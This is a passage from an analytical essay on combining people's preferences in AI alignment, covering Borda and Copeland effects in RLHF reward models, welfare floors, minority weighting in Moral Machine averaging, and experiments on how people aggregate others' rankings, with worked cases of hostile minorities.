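Roko also suggested a way to settle disputes over what happens in someone else's world. If one person spends resources on a computation, anyone else could stop it by giving up an equal amount, and the system would destroy both amounts. Since both sides lose, they would have a strong reason to negotiate. Cederborg objected that people who need few resources could use this to kill others. If each person owns 40 units, ten people who are content with 4 each could give up the other 360 to shut down the worlds of nine others. They could also threaten to do so unless their victims changed how they lived. As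 with the compensation test, people gain power over others by having little use for what they own, but here the losers don't receive even hypothetical compensation.

These objections are mostly about what the advocates want, so a designer could combine the two proposals by applying Cederborg's rule to every advocate. An advocate that never adopted a wish to hurt Steve would have no reason to look for gaps in the rules. The designer would still need to decide which preferences are about Steve, but an occasional mistake would matter less if the people involved lived apart.

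Separating people has its own drawback, because it would remove ordinary effects they have on each other, such as friends arguing, children interrupting their parents, and strangers changing each other's plans. Yudkowsky once favoured ruling out even the smallest effect on a person without their consent, but became less sure. He came to think that removing all such effects would take away a large part of human nature, including parts worth keeping. People who wanted to keep these effects could choose to live in a shared world, but they would then need a rule for combining their preferences about that world.

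## What studies of present AI systems and of human judgement show

No present AI system extrapolates people's preferences. But developers train language models on the choices of people who disagree, and this training has to combine their preferences. Studies of these models therefore bear only on the combining step, and the models combine the preferences people have now.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda score

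The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers pool the picks and use them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula:

chance that an annotator prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

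If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, the formula predicts that annotators will pick A about 73% of the time. Each answer has only one score, so the method treats disagreement as random error about a score that everyone shares.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what this method does when people really disagree. With unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, the method ranks answers by their Borda score, the average share of people who prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This happens because, at the best fit, the share of comparisons the formula predicts an answer will win equals the share it actually wins, and an answer with a higher r always has a higher predicted share. Some developers first replace the annotators' picks with the majority's choice, which produces Copeland's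 rule instead. That rule counts how many alternatives an answer beats by majority vote. Both are voting rules, which developers may have adopted without meaning to.

In the worked case, Shared benefit has a Borda score of 97.5%, Nothing 65.2%, Demand 34.3% and Severe harm 3%. It would take 55 hostile people to change the winner, which would then be Severe harm.

However, the Borda score depends on which alternatives are on the list. Suppose the AI could also carry out a clumsy punishment, which hurts the 97 more than Demand does and pleases the 3 less. Everyone ranks Demand above the clumsy punishment, but only the 97 rank Shared benefit above it. Each version of the clumsy punishment on the list therefore raises Demand's score slightly more than Shared benefit's. With 64 slightly different versions, Demand wins, although only 3 people want it.

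Language models readily produce such near-duplicates because they can phrase the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, so that 64 versions of one answer would count for about as much as one. But somebody must still decide which answers count as close, much as a designer had to decide which futures to group together to limit Bob's power.

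The method can even overrule a unanimous preference. In practice, a reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so it can't set each score separately. The parameters that best fit the comparisons overall may still get some of them wrong, and Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that these can include comparisons on which every annotator agrees. An AI trained this way could therefore reject a Pareto improvement.

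### What comparisons leave out

Pooling comparisons also loses information about how strongly people feel. Suppose a third of annotators prefer answer A by 3.2 units and the rest prefer B by 1 unit. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group picks A about 96% of the time and the second group picks B about 73% of the time, so each answer wins about half of the comparisons. The pooled data would look the same if nobody cared which answer won. But A has the higher total, because out of every three people, one is better off by 3.2 units with A and the other two are each worse off by 1.

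This protects the 97 from a few people with intense hostile preferences, but it takes away the influence that intensity gave to the vegans and the astronomers. Asking each person for more than one comparison helps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population, under some assumptions about how preferences vary. The time people take to choose may also indicate how much they care.

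A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, uses head-to-head comparisons instead of scores to find the way of answering that does best against any other. With one comparison per person, its guarantee against worst-case welfare loss is essentially the best possible. For a single prompt, though, it amounts to a maximal lottery, so a united 51% would always determine the answer. The guarantee is the best possible only because the comparisons don't measure how little the 51% might care.

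These results about missing information would apply to an AI that could work out only how people ranked the options, but not to one that extrapolated people's full utility functions, since those would include how strongly people felt.

### Maximising welfare with a limit on harm

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) keep track of how strong each preference is and who holds it. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that a person's utility from the option is a weighted sum of those features. For example, someone choosing which patient should get a kidney might give a weight of 3 to each year on the waiting list and 1 to each year of life gained.

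A model's "impact" is how much more of each feature its choices deliver, on average, than a coin toss between the same options. Suppose the patients a model chooses have waited 1 year longer and will gain 2 more years of life, on average, than patients chosen by coin toss. For a person who gives a weight of 3 to each year waited and 1 to each year of life gained, the model's welfare is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. In general, person n's welfare is θₙ · ψ, where θₙ is that person's weights and ψ is the model's impact.

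Welfare is then a simple linear function of impact, which makes it easy to set limits on harm. The designer chooses the impact that maximises

w₁(θ₁ · ψ) + w₂(θ₂ · ψ) + … + w_N(θ_N · ψ),

subject to θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ for every person n. Here wₙ is the weight on person n's welfare and bₙ is a floor below which it may not fall. A floor of zero means that nobody may do worse than under a coin toss.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the result is the same as maximising a weighted sum that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their floors. The floors therefore help to set the weights, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves unspecified.

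They tried the framework on four sets of real choices.

| Choices | Accuracy of the linear model on choices held back for testing | Welfare lost by a random dictator |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two patients should get a kidney | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Which of two recipients should get donated food | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Which of two language-model responses is better | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Which of two groups to save in a trolley problem | 60.1% | 41.8% |

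The last column compares a random dictator with the highest possible total welfare, so it does not measure how much the floors reduce welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues examined the floors most closely on the language-model responses, which 2,387 annotators had compared. Maximising total welfare without floors left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would, as did pooled training and the random dictator. With floors, nobody fell below the limit, but average welfare dropped as the limit became stricter.

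Most of this loss came from a small number of people whose floors affected the result. It is less certain who those people were. When the researchers split each annotator's choices into two random halves and used each half to estimate how much that annotator's participation affected everyone else, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39.

In the worked case, the 3 hostile people can lower the total by 19%. Suppose they resent Shared benefit and rate it at -1. Without floors, the AI still chooses it, for a total of 94. With a floor at Nothing, the AI must again give Demand a one-in-seven chance, and the total falls to about 76.

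With 97 hostile people and 3 targets, the floor helps the targets, as it should. Adding up utilities selects Severe harm, for a total of 670. With a floor of zero, the AI's best option is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of Demand and a one-third chance of Shared benefit, for a total of 388. The floor lowers total welfare by 42%, but the loss consists entirely of pleasure the majority would have taken in the punishment. Without a floor, the designer would have to count each target about 129 times to get this result.

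As with the earlier lotteries, the floor protects the targets only until the AI draws the result. The study's floors have a similar weakness. They set a minimum for average welfare over many decisions, so a person can still lose badly in some of them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a softer limit for public-spirited people, who would accept a personal loss if the gain to society were large enough. A parameter γ runs from 0, for people who accept no loss, to 1, for people who care only about the total. The limit is

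(1 − γ) × personal loss ≤ γ × average gain to society.

When the 3 resent Shared benefit, each loses 1 from it and the average gain is 0.94, so the AI can choose it without compensating them if γ is above about 0.52. But with 97 hostile people and 3 targets, the same γ would also permit Demand, because the majority's pleasure would count as a reason for the targets to accept their punishment.

### Following a random annotator

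Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that if a model given ordinary pooled training faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, its average effect on each person's welfare is the same as if it answered every question by picking a random annotator and copying that person's choice. When annotators choose consistently and each has the same chance of being picked for every question, this is equivalent to a random dictator.

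This result is compatible with the one about Borda scores because the two describe different stages. The Borda result is about how the reward model ranks answers. The random-annotator result is about a model that picks each answer as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts people would. If developers push that model to give only its highest-scoring answer, the choice is no longer random and depends only on the reward model's ranking.

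Here a random dictator describes what the model does, whereas in PCEV it was only what delegates feared if talks failed. Nobody can therefore use it as a threat to win concessions. But if a few annotators want something terrible, they will still sometimes get it. A random dictator can also lose almost all of the available welfare. The loss is greatest when a small group cares a great deal and the majority weakly prefers the opposite.

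The study provides only limited evidence about extrapolated preferences. Its floors protect people only according to the utilities that the model estimates for them, and for trolley problems those estimates predicted choices only slightly better than guessing. Better estimates would still describe what people chose in a survey, not their extrapolated preferences. A floor based on them could protect Fred's welfare as measured by his current preferences, which include wanting Steve dead.

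### When averaging gives a minority too little

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found that a proposal for self-driving cars could give a small group too little, whereas the worry so far has mostly been that a small group could get too much. In the Moral Machine project, millions of people had chosen who should be saved in imaginary crashes. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed in 2018 to estimate the weight each person gave to different factors, average these weights across people, and have cars follow the averages.

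Feffer and colleagues simplified the problem to two groups, each with uniform views. They treated each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, so that only its direction mattered. If a minority makes up a share α of the population and the angle between the two arrows is φ, the average points away from the majority's arrow by an angle δ, where

tan δ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

The minority then gets its way in a share δ/φ of the disputed cases. This share is always less than α, and it falls further below α as the groups disagree more.

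| Minority's share of the population | Disputes it wins if the groups disagree on half of all cases | Disputes it wins if they disagree on five-sixths |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 45% | 43.7% | 36.4% |

These figures assume that everyone reports their preferences honestly. If people misreport, the minority can exaggerate to pull the average towards its view, but the majority can always cancel this out exactly by exaggerating in the other direction. Feffer and colleagues looked for a pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning a pair of non-random reports where neither group could do better by changing only its own. Whenever one exists, the majority wins every dispute. None exists if the groups have nearly opposite views and are close in size. With a minority of 30%, for example, the groups would have to disagree on at least 86% of cases for there to be no equilibrium.

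The minority does badly because every arrow has the same length, so people who care more get no extra influence. Giving every arrow the same length is equivalent to variance normalisation when the options are spread evenly in all directions, as the study assumes. It gives no special power to someone like Bob, because a weighted sum of features can't represent a person who wants one option and finds all the others equally worthless.

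If the arrows could vary in length, the worry about small groups would return. A minority of 3 in 100 would win more than half of all disputes if its members' arrows were 33 times as long as everyone else's. Letting strength of preference count without limit therefore causes this worry, and ignoring it altogether causes the opposite one.

A random dictator rule, which lets a randomly chosen person settle each dispute, would give the minority exactly its share of disputes and leave nobody with a reason to lie. But proportional influence can be unsafe, because hostile people could also be chosen and cause severe harm.

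The result about misreporting would matter less for an AI that could examine people's minds, since people couldn't easily deceive it. The result about honest reports would still hold if the AI averaged extrapolated preferences in the same way. The study can't show whether extrapolation would move the two groups' arrows closer together or further apart.

### How people combine other people's rankings

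Designers choose all these rules, so it helps to know which rules people use when they have to decide for others. In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) studied this with 405 Swiss students. Each student assigned tasks, such as labelling images or filtering hate speech, to groups of five online workers. For each group, the student saw how every worker ranked three possible assignments and then chose one.

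The design removed several reasons students might have had to choose something other than what the group seemed to want. The students had nothing to gain from any assignment. Symbols stood for the assignments, so students who thought nobody should have to read hate speech couldn't act on that opinion. One student in four decided for a real group, without knowing which decision would count, so every student had a reason to take each decision seriously.

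In one of the experiment's 17 sets of rankings, three workers ranked C above B above A, and the other two ranked A above B above C. A majority of the workers preferred C to each alternative, but 61% of the students chose B, which no worker ranked first or last. In another set, four workers favoured C and only one favoured A, and 29% of the students still chose B.

Ambuehl and Bernheim matched each student to the rule that best explained all 17 of that student's decisions. Many of the rules give an option 1 point for each first place, s points for each second place and 0 for each last place. The Borda rule sets s at ½, and a higher s favours compromise more. About 62% of the students followed rules with s above ½. Fewer than 5% followed majority rule, although the share rose to 10.6% when the researchers allowed for every way of extending majority rule to circular preferences. Hardly any required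 unanimity or a supermajority.

The rules fitted the students' choices well. On average, a student's choices looked random in only 1.7 of the 17 decisions, and 42% of the students followed their rule perfectly. The results were similar when Swiss participants decided which political party should receive a donation, and when members of the public in the United States and Sweden chose between charities.

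The students also seemed to guess how strongly the workers felt, apparently taking a low ranking as a sign that someone would really mind. Removing an option the students had not chosen made little difference as long as they could still see where the workers had ranked it, but their choices often changed when it disappeared from the rankings too. This suggests that people want strength of preference to count. However, the experiment gave the students no direct information about strength, so it can't show how much weight they would give to one person's intense wish.

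A liking for compromise could also help a hostile group. If Nothing is left out of the worked case, the 97 rank Shared benefit first, Demand second and Severe harm last, while the 3 rank them in the opposite order. Demand is then everybody's second choice, but it looks like a compromise only because the hostile people want something even worse. Demand gets s points from each of the 100 people and Shared benefit gets 97 points in total, so Demand wins if s is above 0.97. If 20 of the 100 are hostile, Demand wins if s is above 0.8. That is the same four-to-one split in which 29% of the students chose the middle option.

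The students might have seen through this if they had known what the options were, but they saw only symbols. The worst outcome they could impose was an unwelcome task for which the worker would still earn $15. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people would treat hostile preferences or catastrophic harm.

The experiment could still be relevant to CEV in a different way, because Yudkowsky wanted humanity's extrapolated volition to be able to replace the programmers' rule with a better one. It gives some idea of which rules people might favour, but only before extrapolation. Of the students who said whether they had taken a class that covered social choice theory, only 7% had, and hardly any could name Arrow's theorem. Students who learned that their rule could reward a group for wanting something worse might well choose a different one.
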